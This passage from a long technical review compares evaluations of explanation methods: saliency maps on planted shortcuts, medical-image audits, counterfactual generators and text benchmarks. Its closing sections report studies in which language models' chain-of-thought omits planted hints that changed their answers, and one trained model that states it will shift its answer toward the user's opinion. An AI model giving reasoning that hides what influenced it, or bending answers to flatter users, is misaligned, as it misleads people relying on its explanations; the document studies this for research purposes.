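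Raising *r* above 0.5 makes the original image informative again, which allows a further check. Shapley values, which SHAP approximates, credit each group of features with the average accuracy it adds when it comes first and when it comes second. For a perfect model, the planted feature adds 0.5 if it comes first and at least 1 − *r* if it comes second. The original features add at most *r* − 0.5 if they come first and nothing if they come second. The planted feature should therefore get at least 1.5 − *r* of the total credit, or 70% when *r* is 0.8. Some maps of watermarks met this minimum, but for other planted features even SHAP did not follow the expected trend.

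Zhou and colleagues found a similar problem in text. They randomly gave beer reviews one of two labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews with one label and to "a" in the rest, so that only the articles revealed the label. The network was more than 97% accurate, but the articles, which made up 7.9% of the text, received just 10.3% of the total attention weight. Some researchers read these weights as explanations. Zhou and colleagues recommend that before any real audit, developers do a "dry run" by training a model that must use a known feature and checking that their chosen method finds it.

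### Rules that involve several objects

A model may rely on several objects together, rather than on a single one such as a watermark. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2021) gives the example of a model that recognises a baseball bat from the presence of a hitter and a glove. A faithful heat map for this model would highlight the hitter and the glove but not the bat.

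Their simulated version uses small black images with up to three white objects: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. The labels follow one of seven rules. Two are simple, such as "positive if the large box is present". Five are complex, such as "positive if both boxes are present", or a rule that uses one box to decide whether the letter or the other box matters. The objects can be combined to make 12 kinds of image, and the researchers test the network on new images of each kind to check that it follows the rule. A method succeeds if more than half of its attribution falls on the objects that matter.

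With simple rules, most methods succeeded on average. The exceptions included the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation, although guided backpropagation was the best at finding a known tag in Adebayo and colleagues' tests. Every method did worse when the picture also contained irrelevant objects. With complex rules, only one method succeeded on every kind of image that mixed relevant and irrelevant objects, and it did so for only one of the five rules. Integrated gradients, one of the better methods, highlighted nearly every object regardless of the rule, so a user could not have worked out the rule from its maps.

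When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, the worst-case scores fell further, and all methods scored far below the threshold, even for simple rules. They therefore treat scores on the artificial images as a rough upper limit for real use. That is reasonable given the drop they measured, but each step towards realism may affect some methods more than others, and a ranking from one planted test need not hold in another.

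### Shortcuts in real X-ray models

Explanation methods have nevertheless helped find shortcuts that nobody planted. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, applied them to models of published types that seemed to detect COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays. The models relied on confounding factors rather than signs of disease, and they failed in new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues had more reason to suspect shortcuts than the uninformed engineer does, because the way researchers had assembled the training data made shortcuts very likely. They call it "a nearly ideal scenario" for learning them.

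Real shortcuts can also be more like the blur than the tag, with no specific location in the image. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, showed that contrast and sharpness, which depend on the X-ray machine and its settings, can serve as shortcuts in COVID-19 data. Adebayo and colleagues cite a hip-fracture model that relied on the type of scanner. A heat map has no region to highlight for such shortcuts, and the planted tests give little reason to expect that anyone would find them by using one.

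When a map does highlight something suspicious, the false-alarm results make it hard to interpret. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024), heat maps of correct COVID-19 predictions highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart, but also monitor wires, tubes and written annotations. The paper rightly calls these only possible shortcuts, since normal models in the planted tests also produced maps that highlighted tags. To find out whether a model uses a shortcut, someone has to change the image and run the model again, as *RoentMod* does by adding disease to real X-rays with a generative model.

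### Heat maps and radiologists' markings

Many medical studies use no planted shortcuts and compare heat maps with the areas that radiologists have marked as diseased. This practice continues in *MedicalPatchNet* (2026), which uses such markings to compare its own maps with those from three established methods.

Arun and colleagues tested eight methods on X-rays of collapsed lungs and of pneumonia. They scored each map by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is high if the map covers the diseased area and little else. They also averaged all the markings from earlier patients into one map and used it for every new patient.

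| Map | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heat-map method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of earlier markings | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heat-map method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI, which scores whole regions of an image, was the only method that did significantly better than the average map, which is the same for every patient. For pneumonia, SmoothGrad scored higher on a network with random weights than on the trained one. A hospital that wants to know where the disease is should therefore use a network trained to locate it, as Arun and colleagues recommend.

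The markings describe the data rather than the classifier, so they cannot show whether a heat map is faithful. If a classifier recognises collapsed lungs by the chest tubes that doctors insert to treat them, a faithful map highlights the tubes and scores near zero. A good score does not prove faithfulness either. XRAI located disease best, but when Arun and colleagues replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, XRAI's maps changed too little to pass their test. Part of its success may therefore come from the structure of the image rather than what the network had learned.

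### Attention to the background

Comparing heat maps with markings also encourages the idea that a sound model uses only the object. *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance* (Sielemann, Barner and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with six synthetic datasets of German traffic signs, totalling 541,200 images. Three datasets show each sign in its likely surroundings, such as a wildlife warning in the countryside, and the other three use random surroundings. Within each group, the datasets differ in how much the camera angle varies.

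Networks trained on likely surroundings usually gave more weight to the background than those trained on random surroundings, but the difference was small. With no variation in camera angle, KernelSHAP assigned 63.3% of one modern network's positive attribution to the sign after training on likely surroundings and 65.9% after training on random ones. So even when the network could learn nothing from the surroundings, about a third of its positive attribution fell outside the sign. With Grad-CAM, another popular heat-map method, this network's share on the sign was higher after training on likely surroundings.

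The extra attention to the background did no harm when signs stood where drivers expect them. On such images, the network trained on likely surroundings was right 99.89% of the time, against 99.88% for the other network, and Sielemann and colleagues found this slight advantage consistently across networks and training runs. On images with random surroundings, the network trained on likely ones was slightly less accurate, at 99.80% against 99.83%. Whether the background counts as a shortcut therefore depends on where the model will be used.

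The background also matters because a network needs it to detect the outline of a sign, whatever the scenery. When Sielemann and colleagues trained a network on triangular signs alone, so that shape no longer distinguished the classes, the share of attribution on those signs rose from 58% to 66%. This network also had fewer types of sign to tell apart, which may explain part of the rise, but the rise was larger than any change the surroundings produced for the same network under KernelSHAP.

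## Counterfactual examples for tables and images

Counterfactual methods automate this kind of check by searching for a change to the input that alters the model's output.

### The basic search and its criteria

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed the best-known search in 2018. It looks for the changed input *x*′ that minimises

*L*(*x*′) = λ · (*f*(*x*′) − *t*)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′),

where *x* is the original input, *f*(*x*′) is the model's output on the changed one, *t* is the desired output and *d* is a distance. The number λ sets how much reaching *t* counts compared with staying close to *x*.

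Suppose a bank's model adds an applicant's income and savings, in suitable units, and approves a loan if the score is at least 10. An applicant with an income of 5 and savings of 3, written (5, 3), scores 8. The nearest approved point by straight-line distance is (6, 4), a change of (+1, +1). The search comes close to this point only if λ, the weight on reaching the target score, is large. With squared distance, the search stops at a score of 9.33 when λ = 1 and 9.90 when λ = 10, so a developer has to keep raising λ or set the target slightly above the threshold.

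Later methods also aim for other qualities in a counterfactual. *CEL*, a software library and benchmark (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), uses the terms validity (the model gives the desired output), proximity (the change is small), sparsity (few features change), plausibility (the result lies where real data are common) and actionability (the person can make the change). Proximity and sparsity conflict in the loan example. The change (+1, +1) is smaller than (+2, 0), with a distance of 1.41 rather than 2, but it alters two features instead of one.

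### When one feature affects another

So far, the example has treated income and savings as independent. Suppose instead that the applicant saves some of any extra income, so that each extra unit of income also adds half a unit of savings. Raising income by 4/3 is then enough, because savings rise by 2/3 and the score reaches 10. An applicant who followed the advice to earn 2 more would raise their income by 50% more than necessary.

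The counterfactual can also understate the raise the applicant needs. If the better-paid job is in an expensive city and each extra unit of income reduces savings by half a unit, earning 2 more raises the score only to 9, and the bank refuses the loan again. The applicant would need to earn 4 more than they do now.

Running the model again does not reveal either error, because the model does approve the row (7, 3), even though the applicant never has that row in either case. In toy data with independent features, editing one column gives the same row as actually changing that feature, so a method that ignores the links between features can get a perfect score. Choosing the closest row can even favour the plan that takes more effort. Reaching (6, 4) takes 1.5 units of effort, made up of one unit of extra income and half a unit of saving beyond what comes with it, while raising income alone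 takes 1.33. But (6, 4) is closer to the original row than the point the applicant reaches by raising income alone, which is 1.49 away.

A plausibility score helps a little because it penalises combinations that are rare in the data. However, it only measures how common each row is, so it does not capture how a person's savings change when their income rises.

### Counterfactuals where the model has seen no data

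A counterfactual may also be valid only because the model behaves oddly in a region without training data. *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) calls a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example of the same class without the model's prediction changing along the path, and unjustified otherwise.

They illustrate this with half-moons, a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, one red and one blue. A small model with 98% accuracy labels a square pocket inside the blue region as red, although the pocket contains no red training examples. One of the search methods they tested returned a point in this pocket.

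Laugel and colleagues measured the risk by sampling many points around each test case and checking which of the points with a different prediction were connected to training data. They then ran three counterfactual generators on high-risk cases, where more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. The last column gives the results for one of them, Growing Spheres, which looks for the closest point of another class.

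| Data and model | Cases with unjustified counterfactuals nearby | Justified results in high-risk cases |
|---|---|---|
| Half-moons, random forest | 37% | 67% |
| Iris flowers, random forest | 41% | 63% |
| Boston housing, random forest | 63% | 84% |
| Boston housing, support vector classifier | 29% | 93% |
| Criminal recidivism, random forest | 81% | 94% |

With the same type of model, results on the two small datasets at the top understate how often an unjustified counterfactual lies nearby and overstate how often the generator returns one. Logistic regression has no unjustified counterfactuals by design, so a test that uses only logistic regression cannot detect this failure.

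An unjustified counterfactual is still faithful to the model, and an engineer may want to know about the pocket. It is poor advice for an applicant, because the approval has no basis in earlier cases and may disappear when the bank retrains the model. Laugel and colleagues consider such an explanation useless or even dangerous for a physician, who needs reasons based on existing medical cases.

### Tests on tables in 2026

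Furman and colleagues ran 14 methods on 18 datasets, including one of 93,888 loan records and a few artificial ones such as half-moons. No method was best on every criterion. Two methods that use generative models, PPCEF and CCHVAE, almost always produced valid counterfactuals, and these were plausible. Wachter's search found counterfactuals closer to the original row, but these could lie where real data are rare. DiCE was among the methods that changed the fewest features. A method's ranking also depended on the task. When the model predicted a number rather than a class, Wachter's search gave more plausible results than the only other method tested.

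The benchmark measures plausibility with a normalizing flow, a network that estimates how probable a row is. PPCEF generates its counterfactuals with the same kind of network, so it may score well partly because it optimises nearly the same quantity. Two of PPCEF's developers also worked on the benchmark. Furman and colleagues do not score actionability, and they average results over a neural network and logistic regression, although logistic regression cannot produce unjustified counterfactuals.

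In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) checked three common generators on 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets. They ran each returned point through the model and counted the features that had changed.

| Generator | Valid, tree models | Features changed (mean) | Valid, neural networks | Features changed (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 99.97% | 2.3 | 100% | 2.1 |
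| Growing Spheres | 100% | 3.5 | 98.3% | 9.8 |
| Wachter | 92.2% | 20.6 | 89.4% | 20.1 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Wachter's search, which is not designed to keep the number of changed features low. The number still matters in practice, because few people could act on advice to change 20 features.

Ignatiev and colleagues also used a logical solver to find which other features must stay fixed for the change to work. Their running example, recast as a loan decision, is a model that approves anyone who has either a guarantor or both a steady job and savings. An applicant with only the job can get approval by building up savings, but only if they keep the job. If they find a guarantor instead, they will be approved regardless of their job or savings.

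In the neural networks, the solver's explanations changed 2.1 features on average, but 20.6 others had to keep their values. In the tree models, only 8.2 had to stay fixed. The number of fixed features matters to an applicant who reapplies a year later, when age, employment and debts may all have changed. But the requirement is stricter than most people need, because the solver guarantees the result for any possible value of the remaining features. A small change to a fixed feature might not affect the result.

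### Automatic scores and human judgement

Developers use these scores partly as a substitute for asking people. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) tests whether that works. The researchers had 167 people rate whether 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease were accurate, understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. They compared the ratings with seven automatic scores, including sparsity, proximity and closeness to the training data.

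Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score, which compares the distance to examples of the predicted class with the distance to other classes, correlated significantly with the combined rating, at 0.31. The other six scores had correlations below 0.1 in absolute value. In the mushroom data, Liedeker and colleagues infer that people preferred fewer and smaller changes, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.64 in absolute value. In the obesity data, people seemed to prefer more comprehensive explanations, and in the heart disease data there was no clear pattern. Combining scores did not help much. In the heart disease data, the best of 127 combinations explained about a third of the variation in satisfaction, and adding more scores made the predictions worse.

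Individual raters agreed little with one another, which limits how well any score could have predicted their ratings. The study was large enough to detect only strong correlations within each dataset. Its raters were lay people, and it used a single generator, which found a valid counterfactual for only 991 of 2,108 test cases, so the ratings cover only those cases. Still, preferences in the mushroom and obesity datasets were opposite, which is a good reason not to treat low sparsity or proximity values as a general sign of quality.

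Ratings also can't show whether the advice works. Neither this study nor the two preceding comparisons followed people who acted on a counterfactual. To find out, researchers would have to give applicants advice, wait for them to act on it, and submit their new records to the model then in use. A lender would also want to know whether those applicants repay their loans, since someone can qualify under the model without becoming a better borrower.

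### How diffusion models edit images

The basic search, run directly on the pixels of a photograph, often finds faint changes that flip the decision but mean nothing to a person. Most image methods therefore use a generative model to keep the result realistic. A common choice is a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into images by removing a little noise at a time.

Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, add noise to the original image, but not enough to erase it. A diffusion model then removes the noise step by step. At each step, the program estimates the finished image, passes it to a classifier, and nudges the result towards both the desired class and the original image. This is the same trade-off as in the loan example, applied to images that are likely under the diffusion model. Halfway through, the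 program also starts restoring the original pixels wherever the edited image differs little from them, to keep the changes local.

DiME, an earlier diffusion method, ran a full denoising process at every step to get an image for the classifier. Weng and colleagues use a quick estimate instead, which cut the time for 1,000 face photographs from about 12 hours to 46 minutes.

### From face photographs to chest X-rays

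Weng and colleagues first edited photographs of celebrities, adding or removing a smile or changing the apparent age. They could use other networks to check whether each edited face still belonged to the same person, and it did in 99.8% of the smile edits. They then applied the method to pacemakers and chest drains in X-rays, and to rulers in photographs of skin lesions. For these they reported only the edited images' distance from the originals, their realism, and the change in a classifier's confidence that the object was present. The confidence changed by 0.76 on average for pacemakers but by only 0.22 for chest drains, so many of the drain edits were probably unconvincing.

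Weng and colleagues also used counterfactuals for a different purpose. They edited a suspected shortcut and measured how much the diagnosis changed, rather than looking for what would flip it. They trained classifiers on data in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the images with the target label contained the shortcut. At 50%, the shortcut did not predict the label. The table gives the average absolute change in the predicted probability.

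| Label and shortcut | 100% | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Malignant lesion, ruler | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Age, smile | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The change grew with the bias in all four cases. But an auditor with a single model would not know how large a change indicates bias, because 0.13 is the change at the strongest bias for chest drains and is close to the unbiased level for pacemakers. The direction of the change helps to identify bias. Removing a pacemaker lowered the predicted probability of an enlarged heart by 0.40 in the most biased model and by 0.14 in the second most biased, and raised it by 0.01 in the unbiased one.

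### Structural causal models

A diffusion model learns which features tend to occur together, so it may also change the signs of a disease when used to remove a pacemaker from an image. Weng and colleagues tried to prevent this by using only images of diseased patients to train the classifier that guides the edits.

A structural causal model deals with the problem more explicitly. It computes each variable from its direct causes and a separate term for everything else. In the loan example, savings might equal half of income plus a personal term. The applicant's observed savings are 3 and income is 5, so the personal term is 0.5. Setting income to 6.33 and keeping the personal term fixed changes savings to 3.17 + 0.5 = 3.67, which gives the score of 10 found earlier.

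*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) does the same with X-rays. The causes are the patient's age and sex, the direction the X-ray was taken from (the view), and whether there is fluid around the lungs. A generative network converts the image into a code meant to contain everything else about it, such as the patient's anatomy. The researchers change one cause, keep the code and generate the image again.

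No true X-ray exists of the same patient under the changed condition, so Xing and colleagues test for consistency. The network should return the original image when they change nothing, and also when they change a cause and then change it back. Other classifiers check whether the intended change is visible. On the same images, the share of successful changes to the fluid ranged from 32.0% to 47.2% across six classifiers, although all six ranked the competing methods almost identically.

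Developers can also train a generator to satisfy such classifiers. One competing method did this and scored 99.1% on the fluid with the researchers' own classifier, but its images were by far the least realistic.

The approach also assumes that the code is independent of the listed causes and that no hidden factor influences both the causes and the image. Xing and colleagues examined a version of the network in which a simple classifier could still predict the original view from the code with an AUC of 0.967. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

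### The experiment with simulated bias

Xing and colleagues then tested whether their images could reveal a shortcut. They selected X-rays so that the view predicted the fluid at ten levels of strength. At the strongest level, 81.0% of X-rays taken from behind showed fluid, compared with 0.6% of those taken from the front. They trained a classifier at each level, changed the view in every test image and counted how often the diagnosis changed.

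The rate of changed predictions rose from 11% at the weakest bias to 47% at the strongest, while the AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84. A developer who looked only at the AUC of one biased model might miss the problem. As a control, the researchers mirrored the images, shifted them slightly and altered their colours. With these changes, the rate stayed flat as the bias grew, so general sensitivity to altered images did not cause the increase.

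This is good evidence that edited images can reveal how strongly a model relies on a shortcut someone already suspects. The exact rates are less informative. In a second experiment, the rate rose from 7% to 59% across three levels of bias, but it varied widely between training runs at the strongest level. As with planted tags, the researchers also knew which feature to test and had less biased models for comparison.

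Edited images can also help correct a model. When Xing and colleagues added X-rays with the view changed to the training data, the rate at the strongest bias fell from 59% to 11.5%. They used a different version of their generator for the audit, so that the classifier could not pass merely by learning one generator's edits, but the two versions are closely related and may share some flaws.

### Does the edited image reflect the classifier or the generator?

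Researchers can test a suspected shortcut more easily than an unknown one because they decide what to change. When they ask only for an image that flips the classifier's decision, the generator influences what else changes. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that this explains one black box with another. Suppose the generator adds a dark, swollen area to a healthy brain scan and the classifier now reports a tumour. The classifier may have reacted to the darkness alone, and the generator may have added the swelling only because it learned that the two occur together.

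In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging based on diffusion models*, eye specialists could hardly tell the generated images from real ones. This realism makes the images easier to interpret, but a realistic image may still contain changes that the classifier ignores.

Kelly and colleagues create counterfactual images without a generator. For an image classified as healthy, they find the most similar image classified as diseased and identify a small set of its pixels that is enough for the diseased classification. They then choose a small rectangle in the healthy image and gradually move its pixels towards the values in that set. If the classification does not change, they enlarge the rectangle.

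This method flipped the classifier's decision on 85% of 560 brain scans while keeping the images similar to the originals, and on 67% of 277 skin images. The diffusion method in the comparison also flipped decisions on brain scans, but with much larger changes. A third method, which used another type of generator, a GAN, produced counterfactuals that resembled one another far more than the original images did. It had apparently learned to apply much the same change to every image, which does little to explain why the classifier reached a particular decision.

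Methods that make small changes score better in this comparison, and Kelly and colleagues designed theirs to make small changes. Its altered patches may also look unlike anything in the training data, in which case they could be unjustified in Laugel and colleagues' sense. Kelly and colleagues accept this because they want to find out what flips the classifier's prediction, even if it has nothing to do with disease. Their method is more direct for that purpose, but it does not show what the classifier relies on in ordinary images.

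### An audit of skin-image classifiers

DeGrave and colleagues, who had earlier found shortcuts in COVID-19 classifiers, examined five classifiers that distinguish melanomas from similar-looking harmless lesions (*Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI and the expertise of physicians*, 2023). They generated versions of each image that received different predictions, and dermatologists described how the versions differed. The classifiers responded to pigmentation patterns in the lesion, which dermatologists also use, but also to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph.

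Nobody had to name these features in advance, which is a clear advantage over testing a suspected shortcut. The generator could still introduce errors. If it alters the colour balance whenever it alters the pigmentation, the dermatologists would report both. A developer can check this by changing only the colour balance of a real photograph in ordinary photo-editing software and running the classifier again.

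## Counterfactual texts and hints planted in prompts

Changing a single property is harder in a text than in a photograph. To find out how a model would have rated a restaurant review if the reviewer had liked the service, someone has to rewrite the review, and the model's rating depends on how they rewrite it.

### The effect of a concept

A concept in this sense is a property such as good service, which a writer can express in many different words. Its effect on a model's output is

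effect = *f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*),

where *x* is the original text, *x*′ is the same text with that concept changed, and *f* is the model's output. Suppose a model gives four stars to the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" and two stars to a version in which the lobster is terrible. The effect of changing the food from good to bad is then 2 − 4 = −2 stars. Many models output a probability for each of the five ratings, in which case the effect is a list of five differences.

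Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built the *CEBaB* benchmark on this definition. They paid crowdworkers to edit 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable. Each edit had a goal for one of four concepts (food, service, ambiance or noise), such as making the food bad or removing any mention of noise, and the worker had to leave everything else unchanged. Including the originals, this produced 15,089 texts. Five workers then labelled each text, and the majority label matched the goal for 99% of the edits.

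The known answer comes from running the model on both versions of a review, so it can differ from what reviewers themselves think. Changing the service from bad to good raised people's star ratings by 0.98 on average, but it raised the ratings predicted by a classifier built on the language model BERT by 1.42. A faithful explanation of this classifier has to give the effect as 1.42.

An explanation method must estimate the effect without seeing the edited review. Its error is the distance between the estimated and the actual effect, averaged over all pairs of texts. Abraham and colleagues used three distances, which compare the effects' direction, size, or both.

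### Why a simple baseline won

To estimate the effect of better service on the lobster review, the baseline samples another customer's review that praises the food, decor and service and doesn't mention noise. It runs the model on that review and subtracts the model's output for the original. Separate classifiers predict what each review expresses about the four concepts.

This baseline did better overall than six published methods, including TCAV. Only one of the six, which erases a concept from the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally), tied with the baseline on the direction of the effects.

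One reason is that the baseline uses the model itself. The second term of the formula is exact, and the first is the model's real output on a real review, so the only error comes from choosing a review that differs in other ways. As Abraham and colleagues point out, the baseline is also given the direction of the concept's change and predictions for the other three concepts, while TCAV is given neither. The comparison is therefore not quite fair to TCAV as a technique. But people who ask about better service know which change they have in mind, and a method that cannot use this knowledge is less useful to them.

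### Edits written by language models

A year later, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) used a language model to do the rewriting. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, they asked ChatGPT to change one concept in a review and hold the others fixed, then ran the model under study on the edited text. The table shows the average error on CEBaB across five models and the three distances, using either one substitute text or the average of ten.

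| Source of the substitute text | One text | Ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, shown three example edits | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, no examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Best search for a similar review | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| CEBaB's sampling baseline | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the desired value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Edited reviews have an advantage over another customer's review because they keep the original's dishes, style and length. But they may also score well because they resemble the edits that CEBaB's crowdworkers wrote. The top row fits this second explanation, because a small model trained to reproduce those edits did better than the much larger ChatGPT.

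CEBaB cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because its known answers come from human edits. Gat and colleagues found similar patterns on a second benchmark, about people's positions on topics such as abortion. GPT-4 wrote the edits behind that benchmark's known answers, so a method based on language-model edits again had an advantage.

### LIBERTy and the charge of imitation

Some of the same researchers later questioned their own result. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) generated both versions of each text from a structural causal model, like the one linking income and savings in the loan example. Their three datasets contain interviews with nurses about their work, patients' descriptions of symptoms, and job applicants' personal statements.

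In the nurse data, age influences years of experience through the equation

experience level = 0.8 × age level + personal term,

rounded to 0, 1 or 2. Take a nurse aged 34 to 44 (level 1) with a personal term of 0.1. The result is 0.9, which rounds to level 1, or 10 to 19 years of experience. To create the counterfactual, the program raises the age level to 2 and keeps the personal term. The result is now 1.7, which rounds to level 2, or 20 to 25 years. Her licence and seniority may change as well. The language model GPT-4o then writes a new interview from the updated list. It gets the same outline and the same background facts about the nurse as before, and it runs without randomness. An editor told to change only her age would have left her experience as it was.

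The ranking reversed on these texts. The table gives averages over three datasets and five models. The order score is how often a method correctly ranks two changes by their effect on an output, so guessing would score about 0.5.

| Method | Error | Order score |
|---|---|---|
| Search with a network trained on the same task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| CEBaB's baseline | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Search with a general text-similarity network | 0.49 | 0.65 |
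| Edits by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |

Toker and colleagues conclude that CEBaB measures how well a method imitates human editors. People and language models both make the smallest edit that seems sufficient, so their edits agree whether or not the text would really have changed that way.

If they are right, a test that used fictional nurses revealed a flaw in CEBaB, which uses real restaurant reviews. The reversal shows that CEBaB's ranking does not hold everywhere, but it has several possible explanations.

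Whether an edit is right depends on its purpose, because the two benchmarks measure different effects. CEBaB measures how the model's output would change if one thing differed and everything else stayed the same, while LIBERTy includes the consequences of the change. Someone who suspects a hiring model of treating women worse than men with the same record needs the effect CEBaB measures. Someone who wants to know the total effect of being a woman, including any effect through education and experience, needs the one LIBERTy measures.

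This difference probably does not explain the whole result. Toker and colleagues tried four instructions for the editing model on the job applications. When they told it to keep all other concepts fixed, it had an error of 0.54 and an order score of 0.58. When they told it which concepts could change as a consequence, it did slightly worse, with an error of 0.57 and an order score of 0.54. They nevertheless describe the second instruction as the best and used it in the main comparison. If the edits failed mainly because they ignored consequences, the second instruction should have helped. Perhaps the editing model guessed the consequences wrongly, since it never saw the equations.

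### What LIBERTy assumes about texts

LIBERTy also assumes that a text arises the way GPT-4o writes one when given a list of facts, an outline and some background. The outline does not depend on the facts, although a senior nurse might structure an interview differently from a beginner. Because GPT-4o writes each version from scratch, changing a concept also changes other wording. In one published pair, the researchers changed a nurse's gender and department. The first version calls him James, while the second gives no name and rephrases the small talk. LIBERTy counts any effect of this rewording on the model as an effect of the concept.

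So LIBERTy may reward imitation of GPT-4o, much as CEBaB may reward imitation of crowdworkers. The search methods choose among texts that GPT-4o wrote from similar outlines, while a different model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote the edits. The search candidates therefore come from the same process as the texts under study, which Toker and colleagues see as a strength of searching. An employer with a large archive of real applications would have the same advantage, but someone with a few dozen texts would not.

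The winning method also benefited from the choice of models to explain. It searches with a network called DeBERTa, and its error was 0.16 when it explained another DeBERTa trained on the same task. When it explained GPT-4o, its error was 0.48, compared with 0.58 for language-model edits.

The texts do not always express the intended concept values. Human checkers found 94.2% of these values overall, but only 84.7% in the job applications. When a value isn't visible in either version of a text, changing it alters only the wording, so the "known" effect is noise.

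Toker and colleagues reply that the artificial world doesn't need to be realistic, since an explanation only has to be faithful to the model. This justifies using the known answer, which is exact for the benchmark's texts, but it doesn't show that the best method on those texts will also be the best in real applications. Researchers could test whether imitation explains the reversal by asking people to edit LIBERTy's texts and scoring the same methods against both sets of counterfactuals. At present the two benchmarks also differ in text length and number of concepts.

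### The planted-hint test

Many language models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before the answer, and developers read it as an explanation of that answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues introduced a test of this reasoning, which plants a hint in the question and checks whether the reasoning mentions it.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes a typical version of the hint test. The researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B. They then pick another option at random, say D, and ask again with an added sentence stating that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. If the model switches to D, the hint must have caused the change. A second language model then judges whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. If it doesn't, the researchers count the reasoning as unfaithful.

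For three small models, at least 80% of the switched answers came with reasoning that didn't mention the hint. Larger models vary widely. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models with six kinds of hint, and they acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of the cases where it had changed the answer. They acknowledged hints about consistency least often, at 35.5%. These figures depend on how the reasoning is judged. In earlier work by Young, three ways of judging the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

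Zaman and Srivastava object that reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since no short text can list everything that influenced an answer. They had each model answer the same question many times. Over 16 attempts with the professor hint, one model mentioned the professor at least once in nearly 90% of cases, while the other two did so in less than 50%. When the hint was hidden in formatting or metadata, more attempts hardly increased the share of cases in which models mentioned it. In another test, they took reasoning that did not mention the hint and replaced it with three dots. This often changed the answer, so the reasoning had influenced it.

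These results refute the idea that such reasoning has no bearing on the answer. But a reader who sees only one chain of thought may still not learn what influenced the answer, because it can omit a hint that the model would have mentioned in another attempt.

### Training models to mention hints

A model's reasoning has counterfactual simulatability if it helps an observer predict what the model would do on a changed input. Researchers can test for this instead of checking whether the reasoning mentions the hint. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models to improve it.

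In Hase and Potts's first setting, the model sees a question with a hint, and a second language model reads its reasoning and predicts what it would answer without the hint. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state whether the hint influenced it. Hase and Potts then train it to produce the rewritten version. This training discourages the model from leaving a hint's influence out of its reasoning, but not from following the hint. After training, one model concluded that eating a husband's last doughnut was wrong, then wrote that it would adjust its answer to the user's opinion.

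They score the result by

*G* = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared).

An observer who never reports any influence scores zero on *G*. The training hints changed 35% of one model's answers, so the same observer would be right 65% of the time on plain accuracy. The new training raised *G* by 35 percentage points in the headline result, and by 31 to 48 points across four datasets. On logic questions, the observer detected 87% of influenced answers, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%.

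The second setting used more general changes. A language model wrote related questions, for example by replacing "most" with "least" or asking about a gas mixture instead of a mineral one. Here the observer's accuracy rose by about 2 points, a small gain, although it is not on the same scale as the gain of 35 in the first setting. Part of the gain came from more consistent answers rather than better reasoning. On two of the four datasets, this consistency made the model's answers easier to predict without reading its reasoning.

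The training carried over to hints and datasets the model had not seen, but it helped little with hints against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. *G* rose from 53% to 57% for these hints, and from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer. Hase and Potts also saw no transfer between hints and general questions. A model that reliably mentions planted hints may therefore still leave out other kinds of influence. A developer who trains on hints can also no longer use a good score on similar hints as evidence of general faithfulness.

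### Unfaithful reasoning in ordinary prompts

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints in the prompts. They wrote 4,834 question pairs of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", where exactly one answer in each pair should be yes.

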